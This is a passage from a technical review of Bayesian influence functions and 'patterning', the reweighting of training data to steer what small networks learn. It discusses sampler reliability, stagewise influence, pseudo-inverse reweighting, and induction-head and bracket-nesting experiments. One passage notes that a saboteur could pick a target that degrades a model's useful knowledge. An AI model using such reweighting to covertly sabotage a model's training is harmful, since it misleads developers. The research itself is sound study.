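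Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to poor sampling. They write that nobody yet understands how the sampler's settings interact in language models, and they expect better samplers to close the gap. This is plausible, because on images the BIF's LDS was stable over a wide range of settings as long as the sampler's losses had settled. For now, though, a much simpler method that ignores curvature does nearly twice as well on text.

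### Speed on larger models

Speed is one argument for using the BIF on large models. Kreer and colleagues timed the BIF and EK-FAC on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights, scoring 400 training sequences against 18 queries, each a prompt with its completion. With 2,000 SGLD draws, the BIF was about a hundred times faster on the largest models and used about the same GPU memory.

Much of the difference comes from EK-FAC's fitting stage, which used a million texts. The fit is done once and can be reused for any number of queries, whereas every extra training sequence adds computation to each BIF draw. A comparison with only 400 training sequences and 18 queries therefore favours the BIF.

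This experiment measured only speed. Retraining models of this size would have taken too much compute, so there is no LDS for them and no evidence that the faster scores were as accurate. Kreer and colleagues did look at which of the 400 sequences each method scored as most influential for a chatbot's answer about its objective function. Neither method's top-scoring sequences had an obvious connection with the answer. The BIF's top-scoring sequences mostly shared common words with it, such as "my" and "to". With only 400 candidates, there may have been no relevant sequences to find.

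In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Kreer and colleagues list scale as a limitation of the method, which has so far reached about 3 billion weights and 50 million tokens.

### Why the sampling may be unreliable

The usual proofs that SGLD converges require the slope of the loss to grow at most linearly with distance. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate this condition. The loss w⁴ from the previous section illustrates how sampling can then fail. Its slope is 4w³, so with a step size of 0.01, and ignoring the noise, each SGLD step changes w by −0.02w³. From w = 1 the sampler moves gradually towards the minimum, but from w = 11 it overshoots to −15.6, then to about 61, and gets further away with every step.

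A chain that starts at the minimum may never move that far away, and in practice many chains look stable. Even then, the step size probably biases SGLD estimates of the LLC, according to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026).

Hitchcock and Hoogland measured such errors for five samplers, using deep linear networks as Lau and colleagues had. Each sampler was right on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. Plain SGLD also consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions, where the loss is flattest.

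RMSProp-SGLD, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients, performed best. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and it failed in an obvious way when the step was too large. In a small transformer, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates with no obvious warning. Kreer and colleagues also report better results with RMSProp-SGLD. But the benchmark checks only the average loss, and the BIF depends on covariances between losses, which a sampler could get wrong even if it gets the average right.

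Even with a better sampler, researchers would still have to choose a posterior. Kreer and colleagues used values of nβ from 10 to 2,000 and of γ from 300 to 50,000 across their experiments. For the 9-billion-parameter reward model, Wang and colleagues used nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the estimated LLC of a single trained model changed systematically with γ.

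Hitchcock and colleagues chose their settings for the physics transformers by trying combinations until the sampling looked healthy at every training checkpoint they had selected. They leave the robustness of this procedure to future work. Healthy sampling shows that a chain is stable, but chains can be stable for many different posteriors, which may not all predict retraining equally well.

### Scores that change from run to run

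Even with perfect sampling, training would still be random, because networks start from random weights and see their data in random order. Two runs on the same dataset therefore produce different models. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) argue in *f-INE* that an example may appear critical in one run and irrelevant in the next, so a developer can't know whether deleting it was the right decision.

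Panda and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the positions of the first two images of one class. An image got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Across many seeds, classical influence functions, TRAK and TracIn each selected quite different sets of influential examples. The study did not test the Bayesian influence function.

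Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that attribution should predict how the data change the whole distribution of models that training might produce. On this view, a score can be right even if it doesn't predict the result of an individual retraining run, and the LDS tests whether a method predicts the average effect. They write that leave-one-out retraining, which removes one example at a time, "is not broken, just noisy". The noise can be much larger than the effect. Suppose that removing an example raises a test loss by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting the effect at two standard errors would take about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it.

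Kreer and colleagues describe the BIF as an attribution method of this kind, one that predicts a shift in the mean. But the local posterior surrounds one trained model, so it may not match the distribution over training runs. Runs that end at different parameters have different local posteriors and can give different scores for the same example. Averaging the scores over several trained models should help, but it takes proportionally more compute. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) does this for TracIn, using ten training runs in its language experiment.

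Even a perfect estimate of each example's average effect might not settle which one to delete. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% but only in one run out of ten, so the average effects are equal. A developer who can train only one model would probably do better to remove the first, and one who trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second.

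The distributional reply also supports classical influence functions, the main alternative to the BIF. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that classical influence functions can predict shifts in a distribution of trained networks, even when the Hessian has no inverse. Their version leaves out the flat directions of the loss, which contributed almost nothing to the predictions in a small regression experiment. If the same is true of large networks, singular Hessians are less of a practical problem than is assumed in the argument for BIFs. That might be one reason EK-FAC performs about as well as the BIF on images.

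### Influence that changes during training

The BIF and EK-FAC sometimes give opposite answers about whether a training example helps or harms. When Kreer and colleagues estimated how training images influenced an image classifier's loss on a picture of a lemon, oranges came out as helpful under the BIF but harmful under EK-FAC. The researchers suggest that both results could be right at different levels of detail, because oranges may help a network to recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another.

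A network may learn these distinctions at different times, in which case the influence of the oranges would depend on when one measures it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derive this possibility from singular learning theory. They consider a transition during which the posterior is split between two kinds of solution, with a share π in the first and 1 − π in the second. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j then has two parts:

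Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within each solution + π(1 − π)ΔᵢΔⱼ

Here Δᵢ is the difference between the two solutions in average loss on example i. The factor π(1 − π) is largest when the posterior is split evenly between the solutions and falls to zero as it concentrates on one of them. Suppose the covariance within each solution is 0.01, and the new solution lowers the loss on i by 0.4 and on j by 0.5. The BIF is then −0.01 before the transition, −0.06 at its midpoint and −0.01 afterwards. If the new solution instead raises the loss on j by 0.5, the BIF at the midpoint is +0.04, so a helpful example temporarily becomes harmful. Influence can also change permanently if the covariance differs between the two solutions.

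This argument applies to the full posterior. A local posterior around one checkpoint may contain only one of the two solutions, so experiments are needed to determine whether the peak appears in practice.

Lee and colleagues first looked for changes in influence during training in a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network separated animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on the dog helped with the sparrow while the network was learning what animals have in common, but hurt once the network began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog produced a similar pattern over time. They displayed the BIF for the sampler settings that agreed best with this retraining, which makes the match less impressive, but an exact calculation for the network also showed the changes. Damped classical influence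 functions showed them too, so the effect isn't specific to the BIF.

They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. This raised the network's loss on the cat most around epoch 3,000, when the measured influence was lowest, and lowered it most around epoch 6,000, when the influence was highest.

Researchers tracked the average Bayesian influence function (BIF) between groups of tokens as Pythia models trained. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon began to interfere with each other. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence influenced each other more and more strongly until about step 30,000, then less strongly. Earlier research had found that the induction circuit, which handles such repetitions, strengthens and declines on a similar schedule. In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, the heads that form this circuit began to change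 shortly before the influence rose, so the BIF tracked the transition but did not predict it.

The experiment most relevant to data curation tested whether the effect of reweighting data depends on when in training it happens. Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps, and gave repeated-sequence tokens four times their usual weight in the loss during a single 500-step window. They tried windows starting at different points between step 0 and step 5,000. In an ordinary run, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows, when the BIF between these tokens was relatively high, delayed the heads or prevented them from forming properly. Extra weight at step 2,000 made little difference. At steps 4,000 and 5,000, when the BIF was falling quickly, it sped up learning, and heads formed as early as step 5,000.

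This is causal evidence that the same extra weight can help or hinder depending on when it is applied. But all the runs shared one initialisation and data order, so the experiment doesn't show whether the best window would be the same with a different initialisation or data order. It also measured how strongly the heads copied repeated sequences, and forming one circuit faster doesn't necessarily make the finished model better.

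If the pattern is general, a single weight for each example is too crude. An example that helps early and harms later could have a total effect near zero, yet a developer relying on a score from the end of training would lower its weight throughout. A better scheme would let the weights change during training, which requires scores from several checkpoints. Comparing those scores is difficult, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which uses the local BIF as a second measure of influence, does not treat absolute values from different checkpoints as comparable. Lee and colleagues could compare their windows with the BIF from a complete ordinary run, but a developer who trains a large model only once would have to measure influence as training proceeds, or assume that a smaller model goes through the same stages in the same order.

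## How is a measured response turned into weights on the training data?

A susceptibility predicts how an observable will respond to a change in the data. In patterning, the researcher inverts this calculation by choosing a response and solving for the change in the data that should produce it. Wang and Murfet present patterning as the counterpart of interpretability, because the same measurements can help researchers both understand a network's structure and shape it.

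### The patterning equation

Arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with one row for each observable and one column for each training example. Let dh be a list of small changes in the data, one per example, and let dμ be the resulting changes in the posterior averages of the observables. To first order,

dμ = χ dh

Wang and Murfet leave out a constant factor here that affects the size of the response but not its direction. Using the equation in reverse means replacing dμ with the list of desired changes, called the patterning target, and solving for dh.

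There are usually far more training examples than observables, so the equation has many solutions. With three observables and 74,508 examples, the size of the reward model's training set, the solutions form a space of 74,505 dimensions. Patterning takes the solution with the smallest sum of squared changes, which tends to spread the change over many examples. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse of χ, written χ†, gives this solution directly:

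dh = χ† dμ

If no change in the data achieves the target exactly, the same formula gives the smallest change whose predicted effect comes as close as possible.

When no row of χ is a linear combination of the others, χ† equals χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹. The matrix χχᵀ has one row and one column per observable, so three observables require inverting only a 3×3 matrix, and nearly all the computation goes into measuring χ.

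Wang and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse to give each example j a score, and turn the score into a data weight:

ρⱼ = 1 + α(χ†dμ)ⱼ

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. The predicted change in the observables is αβ times the target, where β is the inverse temperature of the posterior, so doubling α has the same effect as doubling the target. Each row of χ should sum to zero, because susceptibilities average to zero over the training data. The scores then sum to zero too, so the total weight stays the same. Estimated rows don't sum to exactly zero, so Wang and colleagues also divide the training loss by the sum of the weights.

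### A calculation with three examples

Suppose there are two observables, both losses, and three training examples, with these susceptibilities:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Loss B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Extra weight on example 1 raises loss A, extra weight on example 2 raises loss B, and extra weight on example 3 lowers both.

The target for lowering A without changing B is (−1, 0). The scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ must satisfy s₁ − s₃ = −1 and s₂ − s₃ = 0, so every solution has the form (t − 1, t, t). The sum of squares, (t − 1)² + 2t², is smallest at t = 1/3, which gives the scores (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3). With α = 0.6, the three weights are 0.6, 1.2 and 1.2. At β = 1, the predicted change is −0.6 in A and zero in B.

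The extra weight on example 3 lowers B as well as A. Raising the weight of example 2, which doesn't affect A and makes B worse, cancels the effect on B. If we multiplied each example's column by the target without the correction (χχᵀ)⁻¹, the scores would be (−1, 0, 1), which would lower A by 2 and B by 1.

If the goal is to lower both losses, the target is (−1, −1). The scores are now (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), and α = 0.6 gives weights of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4. The predicted change in each loss is −0.6.

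### The target is a free choice

The calculation is the same whatever the losses measure. If A is the loss on questions where an elaborate style favours the wrong answer, and B is the loss on questions where style doesn't indicate the right answer, the target (−1, 0) is meant to reduce a bias. If A and B are the losses on a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark, the target (−1, −1) is meant to make the model more capable. The opposite target, (1, 1), gives weights of 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6 and should make the model worse at both. A developer might choose a target like this to reduce a model's dangerous knowledge, as might a saboteur who wanted to reduce its useful knowledge.

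Wang and Murfet write that ordinary data curation usually targets overall measures such as benchmark accuracy, while patterning targets the mechanisms inside the network. Their own observables do target mechanisms, but the choice of target only changes which rows go into χ, and the equation is the same for any rows. In the later work on the reward model, Wang and colleagues used benchmark losses for every row. They point out that the same method applies to any bias a benchmark can measure, and by the same reasoning it applies to any skill one can measure.

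Someone who wanted to apply patterning to capabilities could therefore use the same method with a different target. Whether the target is achievable depends on the data and the model.

### Pairs of data patterns and structures

The singular value decomposition of χ shows which targets are easy to reach. It splits the matrix into a sum of simple pieces, called modes:

χ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode pairs a data pattern v (a way of shifting weight among the examples) with a structure u (a combination of observables that respond together). The singular value σ measures how strongly the two are coupled. All the u's and v's have length one, and the patterns are at right angles to each other, so shifting the data along one pattern moves only the structure paired with it.

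The three-example matrix has two modes:

| Data pattern | Response | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on 1 and 2, less on 3 | A and B rise together | √3, about 1.73 |
| More weight on 1, less on 2 | A rises and B falls | 1 |

A response of size one requires a change of size 1/σ in the data. Moving the two losses apart therefore takes a change 1.73 times as large as moving them in the same direction by an equal amount.

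The difference can be much greater when B measures nearly the same thing as A. Suppose B's row were (1, 0.1, −1.1). Lowering both losses by 1 would take scores of (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), but lowering A's loss by 1 while raising B's by 1 would take scores of about (−7.3, 13.7, −6.3). With α = 0.6, the second set of scores would give weights of −3.4, 9.2 and −2.8.

Real networks can have modes this weak. In the small language model that Baker and colleagues studied, one pattern accounted for 99.1% of the variance in the scores of the second layer's attention heads. Singular values are proportional to the square root of variance, so every other mode in that layer was at most about a tenth as strong. Changing how those heads differ from one another would take a change in the data at least ten times as large as moving them all together would.

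No reweighting can reach some other targets. If B's row were identical to A's, the second singular value would be zero, and no reweighting could change the two losses by different amounts. Given the target (−1, 0), the pseudo-inverse would return scores of (−0.25, 0, 0.25), which should lower both losses by 0.5, the closest achievable result.

Reweighting the training data can hardly lower the average loss on the original data, because ordinary training has already minimised that loss and a small shift in the model's weights barely changes it. In the earlier example with data points at 1, 1, −1 and 3, the susceptibility of the average training loss to every point is exactly zero. Elliott and Murfet show that, for regular models, the leading term of the susceptibility is zero whenever the observable's gradient is zero at the trained weights.

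This limits what patterning could do for capabilities. It would help most on a benchmark that differs from the training data, and little on one that closely resembles them. However, real training runs stop near a minimum rather than at one, and there would be more room to improve a model whose training stopped well short of a minimum.

### Why noise does more damage in the inverse

Researchers have to estimate χ by sampling, and even a good estimate can have an inaccurate inverse. Elliott and Murfet explain that an error of size δ in a singular value σ becomes an error of about δ/σ² in its inverse. If the error is 0.02, the inverse of a singular value of 1.73 is off by less than 0.01. For a singular value of 0.1, the inverse should be 10, but the same error could put the estimate anywhere from 8.3 to 12.5.

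The worst case is a singular value that is really zero. The exact pseudo-inverse would leave that mode out, but if noise turns the zero into 0.02, the estimated pseudo-inverse multiplies that part of the target by 50. The result is a large change in the data to produce an effect that no reweighting can achieve.

Elliott and Murfet recommend a standard remedy, ridge regularisation, which replaces χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹ with

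χᵀ(χχᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that the researcher chooses (unrelated to the local learning coefficient). In each mode, the factor 1/σ becomes σ/(σ² + λ). With λ = 0.01, the factor for the singular value of 1.73 falls by only 0.3%. The factor for the singular value of 0.1 stays between 4.9 and 5.0 across the range of error. The false singular value of 0.02 gets a factor of 1.9 instead of 50.

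Ridge regularisation makes the result steadier by giving up much of the attempt to move weakly coupled structures. This introduces a bias, since the factor for the singular value of 0.1 should have been 10. The convergence theorem that Elliott and Murfet proved for estimates of χ carries over to the regularised inverse for any fixed λ, but the estimate converges to the regularised inverse of the true matrix, which still has the bias.

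Wang and colleagues used the plain pseudo-inverse for their reward model, first with three observables and then with fifteen, and did not investigate whether ridge regularisation would change the results. Very weak modes become more likely as researchers add observables that measure similar things.

### Large changes and imperfect targets

Even a perfect inverse gives only a first-order prediction. In the four-point example, the average loss on a query at 2 starts at 0.625, and extra weight on the point 3 lowers it. If we triple that point's weight, the Bayesian influence function predicts that the loss will fall by 1.06, which is impossible because the loss can't be negative. It actually falls by 0.49, less than half the predicted amount.

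Wang and colleagues worked well outside the range where the first-order prediction is reliable. For their three-loss target, αβ was about 1, which in the equation corresponds to raising one benchmark loss by 2 and lowering the others by 1 and 2. For comparison, a reward model that scores both answers equally has a loss of only 0.69. They took only the direction from the theory and chose α by trial. They write that the direction's usefulness for such large changes is an empirical finding, not a consequence of the theory. The direction can also fail. Wang and Murfet once designed data to raise the LLC of an unwanted solution, but that LLC fell instead, although the LLC of the solution they wanted fell further.

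Large changes can also produce negative weights. With the target (−1, 0), example 1 gets a negative weight once α exceeds 1.5, which means training the model to do badly on it. Each of Wang and colleagues' examples is a pair of answers with one marked as better. When a pair had a negative weight, they swapped its labels and used the weight without its minus sign, which they describe as a heuristic. The swap multiplies the push given by the equation by eᶠ, where f is the model's score for the answer originally marked as better minus its score for the other. If f is 2, the push on the model is about seven times as strong as intended.

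A model can also hit the target without doing what the researcher wanted. Wang and colleagues aimed for a higher loss on questions where style favours the right answer, because a model that ignored style would lose that advantage. But a model that had learned to score long answers lower could show the same changes in loss, and the equation does not distinguish between the two. Their three-loss target did have a side effect of this kind, making the model much worse at preferring a full answer to a needless refusal. A finer target, with separate losses for each subject, largely avoided this.

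Adding observables closes some of these gaps, but the equation does not constrain behaviour that no observable measures. The reweightings with the same predicted effect on three losses form a 74,505-dimensional space, and many of them may differ in their effect on everything else. The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest reweighting, which may not have the fewest side effects.

### Before training or during it

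Wang and Murfet distinguish two ways of applying the weights. In the one-off version, a researcher trains a model, measures χ, computes the weights and trains a new model from scratch with those weights fixed. In the online version, which they propose for future work, the researcher would repeatedly measure χ and adjust the weights during training.

Weights calculated once are based on measurements of the finished model, but they apply to the new model from its first training step. This is a problem if an example's influence changes during training, as Lee and colleagues found it can. Online adjustment could take a fresh measurement at each stage and make several small corrections instead of one large one. Smaller corrections would stay closer to the range where the first-order prediction holds.

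However, it would need a new kind of target, because knowing what the finished model's losses should be doesn't determine what they should be halfway through training. Pushing for the final values too early might disrupt a stage that the model has to pass through. Each adjustment would also require another round of sampling.

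## Did reweighting change what small models learned?

Reweighting changed what small models learned in both cases Wang and Murfet tested. In a small language model, they sped up or prevented the formation of a known circuit by changing how much certain tokens counted in training. In a simpler task with brackets, they changed how often training produced one of two rules that fit the data equally well. Neither experiment produced a better model overall. In the language model, the unmodified data gave the lowest test loss.

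### Finding the data behind a circuit

The language model was the two-layer, 3-million-parameter transformer that Baker and colleagues had studied. Its induction circuit continues sequences that have already appeared in a text. Suppose a text contains "the cat" and later "the" again. A previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before, so it records "the" at the position of "cat". When "the" reappears, an induction head in the second layer finds that position and raises the probability of "cat".

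To find the tokens that engage the induction circuit, Wang and Murfet started from the susceptibilities of the 16 attention heads to each token. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of heads whose scores vary most from token to token. The first component, in which the heads respond much alike, accounted for 95.8% of the variance. The second accounted for only 2.2%, but it matters here because Baker and colleagues had found that it separates the circuit's heads from the other heads, and word endings from tokens that continue a repeated sequence. The circuit's heads were separate from the others in all four models that they trained from different random seeds.

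One research abstract in the training data repeatedly names the enzyme "cytosolic phospholipase A2alpha". The name's tokens score strongly negative on the second component, but only from the second mention onwards. This pattern would be expected if the component measures repetition, since the model can't copy the first mention from anywhere.

To move a single mode of the susceptibility matrix, the patterning equation changes each token's weight in proportion to its score on that mode. Wang and Murfet used a cruder version. Tokens that scored below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting, tokens that scored above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the weight changed linearly between those scores. In the fourfold setting, a token that scored −1 got a weight of 2.5. The equation would also have lowered the weight of word endings while raising that of repetitions, but the experiment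 left the weight of word endings unchanged.

### Retraining with more or less repetition

Wang and Murfet trained four models in each setting. They had scored only enough data for about 4,000 training steps, so they repeated it to train for about 20,000, well past the point at which the circuit normally forms. According to *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the response to repeated sequences in this model starts to grow slowly around step 2,000 and speeds up before step 10,000.

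They detected induction heads with the prefix-matching score. To compute it, they gave the model a sequence twice in a row and looked at where each head attended during the second copy. At each token, an induction head should attend to whatever followed that token in the first copy. A head's score is the average share of its attention that goes there.

At weight 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At weights 2 and 4, they formed earlier than in the ordinary models and reached higher scores. The ordinary models usually had one induction head, sometimes two, while models trained at weight 4 often had three. Susceptibilities to repeated sequences changed similarly. At weight 0, they were about a tenth of their size in the ordinary models. At weights 2 and 4, they rose noticeably sooner but ended only slightly higher, so by this measure the extra weight mostly affected timing.

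Lower and higher weights had opposite effects on the same circuit, so a generic disturbance from changing the weights can't explain these results. At weights 2 and 4, the heads' responses to other patterns stayed much the same, but at weight 0 their responses to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets changed too. That may be hard to avoid, because a repeated technical name consists largely of word parts, so ignoring the repetition also removes some of the model's training in spelling.

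### Would a simpler rule have picked the same tokens?

Scoring the tokens took roughly 500 times the compute of training the model. Wang and Murfet did not compare the result with a way of finding repetitions that takes less compute. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule that takes very little compute and needs no model. It sets the weight to zero for every token that completes a pair of tokens seen earlier in the text. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues applied the rule while training a 1-billion-parameter model, more than 300 times the size of Wang and Murfet's, and it removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

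By step 5,000, an ordinary model could complete a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the model trained with the rule. A third model, trained while ignoring the same number of tokens chosen at random, reached 93.5%, so the drop was due to which tokens the rule ignored. Only one of the 128 attention heads in the model trained with the rule ever passed a prefix-matching score of 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

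A one-line rule can therefore do much to suppress this circuit, and researchers could write that rule because they already knew what induction heads do. Susceptibilities might be more useful for a structure that nobody has described, but the induction experiment can't show this because it targeted the best-known circuit in language models. Wang and Murfet also made two changes to the data by hand, without inverting a matrix. In one, they replaced about half of all closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets. The retrained model's susceptibilities to these brackets formed a new group, ordered by position in the run.

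A study of classical influence functions gives better evidence that attribution can beat a simple rule. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) used EK-FAC to estimate how each training sequence affected one chosen head in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. For induction heads, the observable was how strongly the head promoted the correct token to copy. In the smallest model, they scored about a million sequences from the period when the head forms, then either duplicated the top 100,000 or removed their effect on training. Duplication sped up the head's formation and removal delayed it, while doing the same to random sequences had almost no effect.

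Chen and colleagues also tried adding sequences that matched the selected ones in their repeated two- and three-token phrases, their source and their entropy (a measure of how varied the text is). These helped less than the sequences chosen by influence, so the scores had captured more than repetition. Wang and Murfet's experiment has no such control. However, Chen and colleagues did not test susceptibilities, so their result supports attribution in general and gives no reason to prefer the Bayesian version.

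Removing sequences in this study only delayed the heads, which eventually became about as strong as in ordinary training, whereas Wang and Murfet nearly prevented them with a weight of 0. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues dropped at most a tenth of the sequences, and repetition is everywhere in text. Even when they ignored a random 95% of the sequences during the critical period, the induction score kept rising. Stopping a model from learning something so common requires reducing its weight throughout the data, which token-level weights can do.

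### An earlier circuit did not make a better model

Induction heads appear around the time a language model's loss falls sharply, and researchers have long linked them to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Forming them sooner might therefore produce a better model for the same amount of training.

Wang and Murfet measured test loss on the original distribution for one model in each setting. The model trained with unmodified weights had the lowest loss, and the model trained at weight 0 had the highest. The models trained at weights 2 and 4 were in between, even though their induction circuits formed earlier and were stronger than those of the model trained with unmodified weights. The loss at weight 2 diverged from that model's around when the circuit normally forms, and the loss at weight 4 diverged sooner.

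This isn't surprising in hindsight, because ordinary training already minimises that loss, and giving repetitions four times their normal weight leaves everything else with relatively less. Four runs with one seed each are weak evidence for the size of the penalty, but they show no sign of a gain. The models might have done better on text with unusually many repetitions, but Wang and Murfet did not test this.

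The extra weight stayed on for the whole run. A developer could apply it briefly, to help the circuit start forming, and then return to the ordinary data. Chen and colleagues did something close to this when they inserted their selected sequences at one point in training. On general text and factual questions, the resulting models' curves nearly overlapped with those of ordinary models, so the temporary boost did no visible harm but didn't help either.

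Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested the idea on larger models. At each size, they gave every model the same number of training updates. They mixed snippets into ordinary text, each consisting of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The snippets were frequent at first and gradually phased out by the end of training. This raised induction activity, although at 1 billion parameters the clearest early peaks were in the model trained on natural text alone. The table gives their results for perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.

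| Training data | 0.13B parameters | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| With repeated snippets | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |

Models trained only on natural text did better at every size, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. On a set of simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best. When Sabry and Belz switched off each model's strongest induction heads, performance on these tasks at 1 billion parameters fell by 19.5% in the natural-text model and by 14.5% in the model trained with repeated snippets. The snippets had increased induction activity in the smaller models, but they did not make any of the models depend on it more. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to reweighting, because the snippets were random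 tokens, a cruder intervention than extra weight on real repetitions, and they replaced useful text.

Chen and colleagues did find one improvement, a better in-context learning score in their boosted models. This score measures how much lower the loss is late in a text than near the beginning. But Şahin and colleagues show that this kind of score mostly reflects copying. In their ordinary model, the score's sudden improvement disappeared when they left out tokens the model could predict by copying.

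Their model trained without repetitions also makes it harder to judge by test loss alone. At step 5,000 its validation loss was 3.76, far worse than the ordinary model's 2.67. But on 34 tasks that require new answers, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries paired with theirs, it averaged 22.1% against the ordinary model's 15.1% when the answer did not appear among the examples. When the answer could appear there, the ordinary model was slightly ahead, at 20.6% against 19.5%. Removing the incentive to copy made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text but better at some tasks where copying is a distraction. A reweighting can therefore improve a chosen skill while worsening the general loss, which is not a capability gain.

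### Two rules that fit the same data

The bracket experiment tested whether data weights could affect which of two solutions a model learns. The task comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a study of hundreds of transformers trained on simple tasks in which several rules fit the training data perfectly.

The model sees a sequence of up to 40 opening and closing brackets and must decide whether it is correctly nested. Every opening bracket needs a later closing bracket, so "(())" is correct and "))((" is not. The training data leave out all sequences like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. A model can therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting, or by just counting the two types of bracket. Wang and Murfet call these rules Nested and Equal-Count. Accuracy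 on the omitted, out-of-distribution sequences is near 1 for a model that learned Nested, which rejects them, and near 0 for one that learned Equal-Count, which accepts them.

Both rules reach essentially zero training loss, so by the free energy formula the posterior should favour the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). To make training favour Nested, one would look for data that raise Equal-Count's LLC relative to Nested's.

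The susceptibility matrix for this problem has two rows. One gives the effect of each example's weight on the LLC of a Nested solution, and the other gives its effect on the LLC of an Equal-Count solution. If the two rows have the same overall size, the patterning equation reduces to a simple recipe, up to a constant:

change in weight ∝ susceptibility for Equal-Count − susceptibility for Nested

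Suppose an example has a susceptibility of 0.5 for Equal-Count and 0.2 for Nested. The gap is 0.3, so giving the example more weight should favour Nested. Reversing the sign of the gap gives the weights that should favour Equal-Count.

### From measured gaps to hand-written rules

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training examples in 30 of the models from the earlier study. To estimate the gap, they averaged these susceptibilities separately over the three models with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy (all about 0.91) and the three with the lowest (0 to 0.11).

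The examples that most strongly favoured Equal-Count were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". At the other extreme, the examples with the largest gaps were correctly nested sequences with no obvious common feature, so Wang and Murfet used incorrect sequences whose gaps were nearly as large. In these, the two bracket counts differed by two, and closing brackets outnumbered opening ones for most of the sequence, as in ")))(".

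They then wrote rules to generate many new sequences of each type. The original dataset had 100,000 correct and 100,000 incorrect sequences. To make the dataset they call Almost Nested, they removed 36,600 of the incorrect sequences and added two copies of each of 18,300 generated ones. To make Almost Equal, they removed 67,100 incorrect sequences and added four copies of each of 19,000 generated ones.

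This procedure differs considerably from the patterning equation. Susceptibilities were used to find a handful of examples, people described what those examples had in common, and that description was used to produce the data. The experiment is good evidence that susceptibilities can help researchers find influential kinds of example, but it doesn't test whether weights calculated for each example would have worked.

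### What happened after retraining

For each dataset, Wang and Murfet trained 100 new models, using ten random initialisations and ten orderings of the data. They also measured how the LLCs of 15 existing models changed when they switched from the original dataset to each new one.

| Training data | Change in LLC | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | Rises for Nested, hardly changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
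| Almost Equal | Falls for both, but much further for Nested | 0.497 |

With Almost Nested, the results matched the predictions. The added sequences made Nested more complex without changing the complexity of Equal-Count, and all 100 models learned Equal-Count. This is a very large effect, given that both rules classify the added sequences correctly.

Almost Equal moved the models toward Nested, as intended, but it lowered the LLC of Equal-Count, which Wang and Murfet had designed it to raise. The dataset still favoured Nested because only the difference between the two LLCs matters. Suppose they start at 20 for Nested and 18 for Equal-Count. Raising Equal-Count to 21 would make Nested the preferred rule, but so would lowering Equal-Count to 16 and Nested to 15. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order prediction, which is plausible because the dataset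 lost two thirds of its incorrect examples. Alternatively, four copies of one narrow type of sequence may have made the whole dataset simpler, which could lower the LLC of any solution.

The second effect was also much weaker. The rise from 0.310 to 0.497 would be at least 2.7 standard errors if the runs were independent, but they shared ten initialisations, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference in strength to how rare each type of sequence is. Among 100,000 random sequences, about 500 fit the Almost Nested description and about 3,700 fit the Almost Equal one, so the chosen type's frequency increased by a much larger factor in the first dataset.

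The results also show that the theory applies only loosely to ordinary training. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 in the LLC should make one rule 200,000 times as probable as the other. If training drew models from the posterior, nearly all of them should follow the same rule unless the two LLCs were almost identical. Nearly all models did follow one rule on Almost Nested, but the original data and Almost Equal both gave a mixture. The LLC predicted the direction of the change well, but it was a poor guide to how many models would switch.

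### How much control is this?

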